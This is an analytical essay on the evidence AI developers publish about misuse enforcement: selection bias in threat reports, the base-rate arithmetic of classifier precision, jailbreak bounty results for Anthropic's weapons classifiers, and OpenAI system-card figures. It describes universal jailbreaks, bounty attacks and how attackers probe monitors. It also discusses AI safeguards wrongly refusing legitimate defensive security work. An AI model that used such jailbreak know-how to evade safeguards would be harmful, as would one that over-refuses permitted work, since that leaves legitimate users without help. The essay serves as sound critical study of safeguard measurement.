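In the first half, 20% of the ordinary attackers and 23% of the risky ones end up in the study. The study then contains 140 ordinary attackers and 69 risky ones, so 33% of its accounts are risky. In the second half, Anthropic has become much better at spotting the risky ones, and 59.4% of them end up in the study. It still contains 140 ordinary attackers but now has about 178 risky ones, so 56% of its accounts are risky, and its total has grown from 209 accounts to 318. The attackers themselves have not changed, but someone who saw only the accounts in the study would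 conclude that they had become more dangerous and more numerous.

The general formula is:

*s = pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p)*

Here *p* is the share of all attackers who are risky, *r* is how many times as likely a risky attacker is to enter the sample as an ordinary one, and *s* is the share of the sample that is risky. In the example, *p* is 30% throughout and *r* rises from 1.15 to 2.97. Many other combinations would also give 56% in the second half:

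| Risky share of all attackers | Relative chance of entering the sample | Risky share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.97 | 56% |
| 41% | 1.85 | 56% |
| 53% | 1.15 | 56% |

The published percentages fit every row equally well, from the top row, where a change in detection explains the whole rise, to the bottom row, where detection stayed the same and attackers changed.

Two smaller changes could together produce this effect, even though detection alone may be unlikely to change so much in six months. Anthropic had to catch an account and also have enough detail about it to include it in the study. If risky attackers were 1.7 times as likely to be caught and 1.75 times as likely to leave a detailed record, the combined ratio would be 2.97. The ratio would also rise if investigators spent less time on minor cases. Still, nothing in the study shows that detection changed by this much,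 and a mixture of the two explanations seems more likely than either one alone.

Guru and colleagues support their reading with changes in what the users did. Account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a compromised network) rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%, which they take as a sign that attackers were using AI deeper inside their victims' networks. But these figures come from the same caught accounts, so they don't independently confirm the trend. A detector that got better at catching people working inside networks would produce the same pattern.

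Detection may also affect which techniques look rare. Fewer than 12 accounts used AI for remote services such as SSH, which administrators use every day to log in to distant machines. The researchers infer from the rarity of such late-stage activity that most attackers use AI mainly for preparation. They may be right, but Anthropic could also be missing a larger share of the people who ask for help later in an attack. A question about SSH can look the same whether the network belongs to the user or to a victim, while ransomware is much easier to recognize.

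### What would tell the explanations apart

Anthropic could test this by running the classifiers it used in March 2025, unchanged, over stored activity from both halves of the year, then selecting and scoring the flagged accounts by the same standards. If the risky share stayed near 33%, better detection probably produced most of the published rise, but if it reached 56%, attackers had probably changed. The test would still miss attackers who had learned to avoid the old classifiers, so it could understate a real increase.

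It would also help to break the results down by how Anthropic found each account. Automated safeguards found some of the 832, and human investigators found others. If the risky share rose by a similar amount in both groups, a retrained classifier would be a poor explanation for the rise. Anthropic could publish this breakdown, along with the number of accounts in each half, without revealing any detection signals.

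Comparisons with future years will be harder. Anthropic has already used the study's findings to update its classifiers so that they detect the riskiest attackers. If it repeats the study, the updated classifiers alone should raise the share of risky accounts.

### Scores from Anthropic's own models

The trend also depends on consistent scoring. Anthropic's safety classifiers supply part of the impact score, and Claude grades each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. If Anthropic retrained a classifier to react more strongly to signs that someone was inside a network, the classifier could catch more of those people and give each a higher score. Both effects would raise the share of risky accounts, and outsiders couldn't tell the two effects apart.

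Part of the score also reflects Claude's abilities, so someone who made the same request in April 2025 and in February 2026 could score higher the second time because a more capable model was available. The higher score would show a real increase in danger, but not a change in how attackers behave.

A small shift in scores could move many accounts from low to medium risk, because the line between the two is near the middle of the range where most accounts score. If the scores follow a bell curve with about two-thirds of accounts within 10 points of the average, raising every score by about 6 points would increase the share above the line from 33% to 56%. This may explain why the jump looks so much larger than the change in behavior. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the researchers note that the most common techniques hardly changed in frequency.

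They did check one part of the score by removing technical skill. The six riskiest accounts stayed in the same order, and the new ranking of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is good evidence that Claude's skill grades don't determine which accounts rank highest, but it doesn't rule out that the grades rose over time. In the bell-curve example, if the halves were equally large, adding 6 points to every account in the second half would still leave a correlation of about 0.95, although a drift that large in one component would be extreme. A more direct check would be to recalculate the 33% and 56% without Claude's grades, or to have outside analysts score accounts from both halves without knowing the dates.

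The study also treats every account as a malicious actor's. About 55% of the accounts used AI to bypass, disable or tamper with security software, and the analyst's request for a harmless file to test her antivirus settings was close to that. If Anthropic banned her by mistake and then included her account, the study would count her as a threat actor. Such mistakes are probably rarer in the study than among bans in general, because the researchers needed a detailed record of what each user did.

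### How the figures get misread

Of the 832 accounts in the study, 560 (67%) used AI to write malware. One news report wrongly applied this percentage to everyone Anthropic had banned. The company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so that would mean almost a million accounts writing malware. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* avoided the mistake by quoting Anthropic's explanation that the 832 cases were "just a subset" of its bans.

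Even the correct percentage may overstate how common malware is among people who use Claude for attacks. Someone who writes malware leaves the code in the conversation, while someone who asks for a polite email to a supplier may leave no sign that it is for phishing. Malware writers are therefore more likely to leave records detailed enough for the study.

Readers can also form very different impressions of largely the same accounts. As CGTN (2026) reported, Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", though it warned that this could soon be out of date. The first conclusion in Anthropic's summary, two weeks later, was that malicious actors were using AI in ways that made them more dangerous. Both can be true, since a familiar technique does more damage when more people can use it. But finding out how much more dangerous AI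 made these attackers would require some idea of what they could have done without it, which the study does not provide.

### OpenAI's running totals

OpenAI publishes running totals of the operations it has disrupted. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) put the number at more than 20 since the start of that year, and the total had passed 40 by October 2025. A running total can only go up, so the increase isn't evidence that misuse is growing. OpenAI took about nine months to pass 20 and another year to pass 40, but this slower pace isn't reliable evidence that misuse is slowing, because the pace also depends on how many investigators OpenAI employs and whether they count two related groups of accounts as one network or two.

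In October 2026, CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reported 30 influence operations since early 2024. That total is smaller than the one from a year earlier because it leaves out hacking and scams.

Some cases enter these totals by luck. The Decoder's *ChatGPT scams range from silly money-making ploys to calculated political meddling* describes a job scam that OpenAI discovered because the scammers happened to text one of its investigators. Each case can also affect which ones OpenAI finds next. In June 2025, the company wrote that every operation it disrupts helps it refine its defenses.

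OpenAI compares the networks it catches to identify trends. In October 2025 it reported that it was "increasingly" disrupting people who used several AI models. OpenAI said a report by Anthropic had allowed it to link one group to activity on Claude. As developers share more information, they will find more people who use several models, even if the practice isn't spreading.

Attackers who adapt successfully can also be missing from the sample. One scam network removed the long dashes from ChatGPT's answers, or asked ChatGPT to, apparently because people online saw them as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI still caught this network, but if other groups hid their use of AI well enough to avoid detection, the cases OpenAI studies would make attackers look clumsier than they are.

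Changes in detection are less likely to distort a pattern reported in October 2026, because it compares two methods instead of two periods. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The Iranian operation in the report used both methods. Its articles rated a 4 on the Breakout Scale, but according to CoinGape, OpenAI rated its social media activity only a 2. This comparison is useful because the same people ran both efforts and OpenAI exposed them together. But publication alone is enough for a 4, so the articles would have scored higher even if hardly anyone read them.

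OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. People worried about a suspicious message usually say so, while a scammer may only ask for a translation or a job advertisement. If OpenAI recognized every request to check for a scam but only a third of the requests that helped run one, it would find a three-to-one ratio even if the two uses were equally common.

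## Classifier performance figures

Ban counts and case studies leave out the violations a developer missed. A classifier test can measure misses, because the testers know beforehand which requests are violations. It can also measure how often the classifier blocks people who did nothing wrong. Developers publish some of these results, but they are easy to misread.

### How a classifier is scored

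The developer starts with a test set, a collection of requests already labelled as violations or as permitted. It runs the classifier on them and compares the results with the labels. Here is an invented result for 1,000 requests:

| Label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 190 hits | 10 misses |
| Permitted | 4 false alarms | 796 correct passes |

The usual measures come straight from this table:

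- *recall = hits ÷ all violations = 190 ÷ 200 = 95%*
- *false-positive rate = false alarms ÷ all permitted requests = 4 ÷ 800 = 0.5%*
- *precision = hits ÷ all flagged requests = 190 ÷ 194 ≈ 98%*

Recall uses only the top row and the false-positive rate uses only the bottom row, so neither should change much if the developer adds more violations of the same kind. Precision uses both rows, so it depends heavily on how many violations the test set contains.

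The labels come from the developer's own reading of its rule. Suppose 40 of the 190 hits were requests like the analyst's, for a harmless file to test her antivirus settings. The developer labels them as violations because its policy forbids help with antivirus evasion, but a panel of security professionals might label them as permitted. By the panel's labels, recall would be 150 out of 160, or about 94%, and the false-positive rate would be 44 out of 840, or about 5.2%. The same classifier would look about ten times as likely to block an innocent request. Error rates measure how closely a classifier follows the developer's reading of a rule, so they can be low even when the rule is bad.

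Borderline cases have a large effect on recall too. *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an OpenAI classifier that is meant to detect serious misbehavior by the model, not by users. It caught 20 of 21 clear cases, but only 69% when OpenAI widened the test to 63 cases that included borderline ones. Because the first test had only 21 cases, the classifier's true recall on clear cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%.

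### Why most flagged requests can be innocent

A fifth of the requests in the invented test set were violations, but in real traffic the share is usually tiny. As a rough guide, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would violate the company's harassment policy. That forecast is about the model's answers, and requests for help with, say, a biological weapon are presumably much rarer.

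Suppose one request in 100,000 is a violation, and the classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate as before. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are violations, and it catches 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 50,000. Its precision is therefore:

*95 ÷ (95 + 50,000) ≈ 0.19%*

More than 99.8% of the flagged requests are innocent, although precision on the test set was 98%. The general formula is:

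*precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)*

Better recall would barely improve precision, since a classifier that caught all 100 violations would have a precision of 0.20%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its original value would raise precision to about 1.9%. For half the flagged requests to be real violations, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one permitted request in 105,000. Precision depends just as much on prevalence. If one request in 1,000 were a violation, the original classifier's precision would be 16%.

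Whether 0.19% is acceptable depends on what the developer does with a flag. If the developer blocks the answer, it interrupts about 526 innocent requests for every violation it stops. That may be reasonable for a rule against weapons that could kill thousands of people, since 99.5% of permitted requests still go through. But banning everyone whose request is flagged would be indefensible.

Requiring several flags before a ban protects users less than one might expect. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, someone who sends 100 permitted requests a day would get a wrongful flag every other day on average and reach five in about ten days. Someone whose permitted work resembles a violation would probably reach five flags sooner, because false alarms cluster around such work.

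A developer could have people review the flagged requests instead. At five minutes each, they would spend more than 4,000 hours reading to find 95 violations. A second automatic stage reduces that time. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier rechecks every flagged request, catching 95% of the violations it receives and wrongly flagging 1% of the permitted requests. About 90 violations and 500 permitted requests remain, so precision rises to 15% and reviewers need about 50 hours. However, the system now misses ten violations in 100 instead of five.

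The assumed 1% false positive rate for the second stage is optimistic, because the first classifier has already wrongly flagged every innocent request that reaches that stage, and a similar classifier may make the same mistake. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% of these requests, precision would still be under 1%.

### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

The most detailed tests Anthropic has published are for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated the classifiers' training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field, because someone without expertise would need many correct answers to build a weapon.

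Anthropic's headline results come from two systems. The first was a prototype, which the researchers tested through a bounty program. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per successful report, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. No participant got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

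But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. High recall means less at that refusal rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would have perfect recall. The result showed that such a defense was possible, but no company could have sold a product that refused so many ordinary requests.

The second system covered only chemical weapons and was far less strict. The researchers tested it with automated attacks, including a set of 5,681 that used techniques left out of its training. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a shorter account of the work, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of about 19, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the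 model.

Bounty participants spent thousands of hours attacking the system that refused 44% of traffic, not the one with the 0.38-point figure. The researchers keep the two apart, but someone who remembers only the best numbers will think one system achieved both. When the researchers applied their improved method to the wider range of weapons, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

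The 86% figure also applies only to one collection of attacks. The researchers had removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. Prompts sampled from the bounty succeeded only about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. Neither percentage is the chance that a typical jailbreak attempt against Claude will work.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. One, called an exchange classifier, reads the model's answer together with the request that prompted it. The next adds a first stage that uses little compute. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very small calculation on the model's internal activity.

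| System | Attackers' queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none got all eight answered.

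The reduction in extra computing is large and hard to dispute. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1%. The evidence that this version resists attack better than the two-stage system is much weaker, because it rests on attackers finding one vulnerability rather than five. If both systems were equally easy to break, attackers would be expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. The researchers had also changed the questions and the bounty terms after testing the first two systems.

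In Cunningham and colleagues' table, the final version's refusal rate was about a third lower than the previous generation's and slightly higher than the two-stage system's. They also compare its rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, an apparent fall of almost nine-tenths, but the older figure was an increase in refused conversations for a different system with a different list of forbidden content.

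The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers assessed real traffic without controlling what users saw. Out of every million queries, the probe passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 500. If one query in 100,000 were a real violation, at most ten of those 500 refusals would be correct, though the average user would still have only one query in 2,000 refused.

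The average rate does not show which users are wrongly refused. The researchers found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although combining the two helped because they tended to make different mistakes. In the earlier study, Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in wrongful refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. A chemistry student's chance of being wrongly blocked could be many times the published rate.

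### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI screens conversations in two stages as well. A fast classifier picks out those about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether an answer is dangerous enough to block. In the GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, OpenAI reports an overall recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity for this system. The section on its performance doesn't include a false-positive rate.

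Without a figure for how many harmless requests are wrongly flagged, the gap between the two fields is hard to interpret. The cybersecurity monitor may simply be worse, or OpenAI may have deliberately accepted lower recall to avoid blocking legitimate users. OpenAI also reports that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they can create friction for harmless users. The increase could include many more real violations, many more harmless requests, or both.

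The test set was deliberately difficult. It mixed borderline and plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior that OpenAI hadn't seen in use. Recall may therefore be higher on obvious violations, but it could be lower on kinds of misuse that neither the investigators nor the writers of the synthetic examples had thought of.

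OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two rates from SecureBio, an outside organization that tested whether the safeguarded models refused dangerous biology requests and answered harmless ones.

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra halved the share of harmful requests let through (first column), but it also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 1% to 4.7% (second column). If harmless requests outnumbered harmful ones by 1,000 to one, and real requests resembled those in the test, Astra would refuse about 220 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. That could still be worthwhile for the most dangerous biology, but readers need both figures to judge.

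Developers face this trade-off whenever they set a threshold. Only a better classifier, or better information about the user, can improve both rates at once. A developer that publishes only one rate could have achieved it by letting the other get much worse.

Overall results can also hide this trade-off. OpenAI describes Astra as better overall than its predecessors at handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. But in OpenAI's biology tests of the model without the extra monitors, needless refusals rose slightly, from 1.1% to 2.2%, while handling of the most dangerous requests improved greatly. The overall description can still be accurate, but biologists need the results for their field.

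The Astra card also shows that whether a refusal counts as an error depends on the rule used to label requests. OpenAI tested whether its safeguards allowed useful defensive work, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit to confirm a security flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of those tasks under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a program for defenders OpenAI has vetted. OpenAI presumably regards most of the refusals under ordinary access as correct, because it reserves this work for people it has vetted, but an honest researcher outside the program would call nearly all of them mistakes.

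### Test sets, paid attacks and real traffic

These results come from three kinds of evidence, and none can stand in for the others.

Unlike a fixed test set, attackers adapt and can keep trying, so the success rate per attacker can be far higher than the success rate per attempt. If each attempt had a 4.4% chance of success, as in Anthropic's automated test, and the chances were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, one success is much less than a universal jailbreak, and repeated failures may get the account banned.

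According to the GPT-5.6 card, the system caught 80.6% of cybersecurity violations in OpenAI's test set, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in that field in every round of its testing, often within hours. The institute had help that criminals wouldn't, including the exact wording of OpenAI's internal policy and immediate feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These findings don't contradict the 80.6% figure, because most people who misuse a model aren't experts with a copy of its internal policy, and the monitor may well catch four in five of them.

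Paid attacks measure how much effort participants need to break a safeguard. No participant in Anthropic's bounty for the two-stage system found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty in which nobody finds a jailbreak is stronger evidence when the attackers are skilled and well paid, so the hours they spent aren't enough to judge the result. A bounty also can't measure the false-positive rate, because participants aren't sending ordinary requests.

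A bounty can also reveal faults outside the classifier. In the 2025 bounty, one report appeared to show a completely successful attack until Anthropic discovered an implementation error. The classifier had correctly flagged the answers, but the surrounding software briefly kept sending text afterwards. A test of the classifier alone would have counted those answers as successful detections.

Real traffic is the best place to measure wrongful blocks. A developer can have people read a random sample of, say, 1,000 blocked requests and report what share were violations, which estimates the classifier's precision. Measuring recall this way is nearly impossible. In the earlier example, the classifier missed five violations in 10 million requests, so reviewers would have to read about two million unflagged requests to find one. Sampling only requests that scored just below the threshold would take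 less time, but it would miss violations with very low scores.

Recall in real use is the figure outsiders would most like to have, but it is also the hardest for developers to provide. Recall on a test set can substitute for it, but how useful that is depends on how well the test set represents misuse that nobody has found yet.

### What developers could safely publish

A developer can disclose how often its classifiers make each kind of mistake without revealing a threshold or a detection signal. For a cybersecurity classifier, the disclosure might look like this, with invented numbers:

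| Type of request, tested September 2026 | Requests tested | Violations missed | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing malware | 2,000 | 9% | |
| Analyzing malware | 3,000 | | 6% |
| Debugging and patching | 5,000 | | 0.4% |

Such a table could show the analyst that about one in 17 of her malware questions will run into trouble, probably through no fault of her own. She could then plan around that or choose another tool.

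The developer would also need to explain where the test requests came from, who labelled them, how often the labellers disagreed, and whether the classifier had trained on similar examples. It would need to date the figures, because retraining the classifier or changing its threshold makes old rates obsolete. A refusal rate for real traffic, with the precision from a random sample of blocked requests, would show whether the classifier performs as well in use as it did in testing. EU law already requires some reporting of error rates for automated moderation.

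The labels should follow the published policy. If Anthropic labelled every request inside Fable 5's safety margin as correctly blocked, even the benign ones, the analyst's malware questions would disappear from the last column, and the table would show a nearly perfect classifier.

One objection is that publishing even these rates would help attackers. An attacker choosing between fields could see from OpenAI's figures that its monitor missed 19% of the cybersecurity violations in its test set but only 5% of the biology violations. Regular updates might reveal whether a recent weakness had been fixed. If every developer published comparable rates, attackers could choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

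An attacker who knows that a monitor misses a fifth of violations still doesn't know which violations it misses. He has to try requests to find out, and he learns more about his own project from each attempt than from an average over thousands of other people's requests. Zhipu's employees found American models with weaker safeguards without a published table of such rates. Honest users can't experiment this way, because every blocked attempt may bring them closer to a ban, so they would learn more from published rates than a determined attacker would.

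This reply is less convincing for narrow categories. Attackers could exploit a published recall of 40% on one kind of malware, so a developer has good reason to keep that figure private until it has fixed the problem. Wrongful-block rates are much safer to publish by narrow category. A low rate for debugging might encourage an attacker to disguise his request as debugging, but he would probably have tried that anyway. A sensible compromise is to publish both rates for each broad field, measured on the same test set and date, and only wrongful-block rates for narrower categories.

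OpenAI's practice suggests that much of this is feasible. It published overall recall for biology and for cybersecurity, along with SecureBio's paired rates for biology. Only an internal report contains the details it thought attackers could use. The main omission is the rate at which its cybersecurity monitor blocks permitted work, which is the figure analysts most need and would be of little use to attackers.

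## Whether enforcement evidence can show that a rule is sound

Even if a developer published both error rates for every broad field, and the rates were very low, the analyst could still object that the developer had no good reason to forbid her harmless test file. She would be questioning whether the rule is sound, meaning that it forbids what there is good reason to forbid, permits the rest, and spreads its burdens fairly. Developers rarely claim outright that their enforcement figures prove their rules are sound, but someone who reads a year of their reports can easily come to believe it.

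### From enforcement to soundness

Spelled out, the tempting argument is short:

1. The developer enforces its rule.
2. The people it catches are real wrongdoers.
3. It rarely makes mistakes.
4. Therefore the rule is sound.

Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in half a year, so it is clearly enforcing its rules, but a company can enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one. Anthropic used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users complained that the ban also limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. Stricter enforcement would have stopped more of that work.

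The second premise is often true. Business Today reported that the Iranian operation OpenAI exposed in October had used seven invented journalists, whose bylines appeared on almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Few people would defend that. But if OpenAI had banned everyone who mentioned Iran, it would have caught the same operators, along with students writing essays about the 1979 revolution. A case study shows that a rule covers some conduct worth stopping. To judge whether the rule is too broad, readers also need to know whether a narrower one would have caught the same people.

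The third premise is doubtful, since counts of overturned bans leave out everyone who never appealed. Even if it were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because an "error" in these reports means a departure from the developer's own rule.

Anthropic uses "false positive" this way in a letter about its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals fewer blocks. In the letter, copied by Fintable (2026), the company's Safeguards Team explains that a block may be a false positive if the activity falls "within the dual-use scope of your approval". By that definition, if a defender without approval sent the same request and got the same block, that block would not be a false positive.

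The wording on bans raises the same problem. In July, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) said the company might act if it "learn[ed]" that a user had violated its policies. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect in November says the company may act if it suspects a violation. The two texts may describe the same practice. But if suspicion is enough, a ban on an innocent user who looked suspicious follows the rule, even if a reviewer later reverses the ban.

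A rule change can also turn a correct block into a mistaken one. When Anthropic narrowed its political rules in 2025, it kept a prohibition on voter and campaign targeting. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the October 2026 revision dropped the blanket ban on personalized targeting, allowing work such as preparing voter information in different languages. If Anthropic had blocked a charity for tailoring such information on 11 November, the day before the revision took effect, the block would have counted as correct, but the same block on 13 November would have been a false positive.

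### Two developers with the same error rates

Two hypothetical developers each receive a million requests about computer security. Each gets 1,000 requests from attackers, 99,000 from defenders doing similar work, and 900,000 ordinary questions, such as how to set up a password manager. The first developer forbids only the attackers' requests. The second can't tell attackers from defenders, so it forbids all 100,000 of their requests.

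Each developer's classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and each developer reports this truthfully. If the second classifier catches attackers and defenders equally well, the results look like this:

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the rule forbids | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Attackers' requests blocked | 950 | 950 |
| Defenders' requests blocked | 99 | 94,050 |
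| Ordinary requests blocked | 900 | 900 |
| Total blocked | 1,949 | 95,900 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 49% | 99% |

The two developers stop the same number of attackers' requests, but the second blocks 950 times as many requests from defenders. None of those 94,050 blocks counts as an error. Publishing precision as well would make the comparison more misleading, because the broad rule scores twice as high. When a developer forbids more of what its classifier tends to flag, flags that would have been false positives are counted as correct.

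The example also understates the first developer's error rate. Telling attackers from defenders who do the same work is much harder than recognizing the work itself, so a narrow rule will usually have worse error rates. If the first classifier wrongly flagged 5% of defenders' requests, it would block 4,950 of them, and its overall false-positive rate would rise to about 0.59%. A customer who compared the two published rates would conclude that the second developer was nearly six times as careful with innocent users, even though it blocked 19 times as many defenders' requests. A developer that wants impressive error rates therefore has an incentive to write broad rules.

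Anthropic took an approach to Fable 5 similar to the second developer's, for the same reason. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company made the model broadly available "while blocking dual-use cyber work". Cycode, a security company that joined the verification program, describes the high-risk part of that work as having "clear legitimate defensive applications".

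Disclosing the total share of requests blocked would be useful, since it is 0.2% for the first developer and 9.6% for the second, but the second could reply that it attracts more attackers. The share of defenders' requests blocked would settle the matter, since it is 0.1% for the first developer and 95% for the second. A developer can't use its own rule to decide who counts as a defender, because the result would then depend on the rule being tested. It could instead measure the rate among organizations whose work it has verified, or ask outside security professionals to sort a sample of requests by purpose.

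### Signs that a rule is too broad

People harmed by a bad rule often object, and their objections can reach the developer through its enforcement system. Appeals aren't a very good channel for these objections, because a reviewer normally asks whether the ban followed the rule, and someone who broke a bad rule can be expected to lose. Overturns would be more revealing if reviewers kept making exceptions for one kind of work, such as malware analysis, because that would suggest that even they found the rule too strict there. A single total of 42,000 overturns can't show such a pattern.

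Complaints can challenge the rule itself, and they seem to have succeeded against the old ban on political content. But complaints and appeals both tend to miss people who obeyed the rule. If a campaign volunteer read that ban and never opened Claude, Anthropic had no request to block and the volunteer had nothing to appeal. Enforcement figures therefore show less of an overbroad rule's burden when people know the rule well and follow it.

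Tests of needless refusal measure the burden more directly. Testers collect requests that they think any sensible rule would permit, including some that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen process on a server, and count how many the model refuses. The result depends heavily on who picks the requests. If the second developer picked only requests that its rule permits, it would leave out all the defenders and find a refusal rate of 0.1%, while working defenders who used last month's tasks would find a rate of about 95%.

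OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on useful defensive tasks comes close to the defenders' version. The wide gap it found between ordinary and vetted access gives a rough idea of how much the restrictions hinder a capable defender whom OpenAI hasn't vetted, though it doesn't make the restrictions wrong.

Anthropic's verification program provides similar evidence. The company's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* acknowledges that many practitioners do legitimate work that overlaps with the dual-use category. When Anthropic approves one of them, it accepts that the default rule blocks work that this person has good reason to do.

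The program has had three tiers since 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with permission, and Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic still prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

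The new tiers seem to have loosened the rules for approved users. Previously, approval couldn't lift blocks on prohibited uses, which for Fable 5 included developing malware and evading antivirus software. Anthropic's list of uses prohibited in every tier mentions neither, though the list isn't complete. Red Team Access also includes "offensive tool development".

It's hard to tell whether enforcement evidence prompted this. Neither the August announcement nor Anthropic's October help page cites a number of blocked defenders, a false-positive rate or a test of needless refusal. In August, Anthropic argued instead that malicious users have much less opportunity to steer a model towards harm when they only receive a finished patch or a security alert than when they have direct access to the model. This argument is reasonable, and readers can assess it without figures.

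Anthropic does collect relevant evidence. In the letter copied by Fintable, it promises that staff will review each block that users report through a special form and use the feedback to refine the safeguards. It also warns approved users that they may still be blocked while doing "allowed security work". If Anthropic published how often this happens, readers could better judge how well the program fixes the problem.

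The number of applicants would be limited evidence about the default rule. Anthropic says that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand. Many organizations may be applying because the default rule blocks their work, but every tier also includes Mythos models, so some may mainly want a more capable model. Comparing the share of a team's requests that Anthropic blocked on the same model in the months before and after approval would show which reason applies.

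### Misuse that the rules didn't cover

A rule can also forbid too little. The best evidence of this would be a case of serious harm by a user who broke no rule. Threat reports rarely include such cases, because developers mostly write them about people they banned for violations. Anthropic says in its September report that it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards, but it can do that without changing a rule, for example by retraining a classifier.

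Changes to the policy are more promising evidence, and at least they are publicly recorded. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks these changes, has recorded five versions. The August 2025 revision has the clearest connection to reported misuse. Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks, and cited its March 2025 threat report as the reason. That report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), described a novice who used Claude to create malware beyond their own skill, and someone collecting leaked passwords for security cameras.

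The new section followed a report of misuse, but it may have made the rule clearer without making it broader. Anthropic had already treated these cases as misuse in March, six months before the section took effect, so the old policy presumably covered them. In the same announcement, Anthropic rewrote its language on law enforcement and stated that this didn't change what was allowed or prohibited.

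The October 2026 revision raises the same question. The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports that Anthropic extended its weapons ban to the software and components that make weapons work, and to arming drones. The company explained that people had repeatedly tried to use Claude to develop guidance and control software. РБК-Україна's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* reports that the new section on deceptive campaigns followed cases where state media, propaganda organizations and private firms used Claude to run networks of bots and fake news sites.

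Anthropic cites enforcement experience when it tightens a rule, although it describes the kinds of misuse it found and not how often they occurred. That experience doesn't show that the old rules had a gap. Anthropic had banned the attack-drone team before it revised the weapons rule. If the team was working from Russia, where Claude isn't available, the company could have banned it for that reason alone. To show a gap, Anthropic would have to describe someone it wanted to stop whose conduct the old policy allowed.

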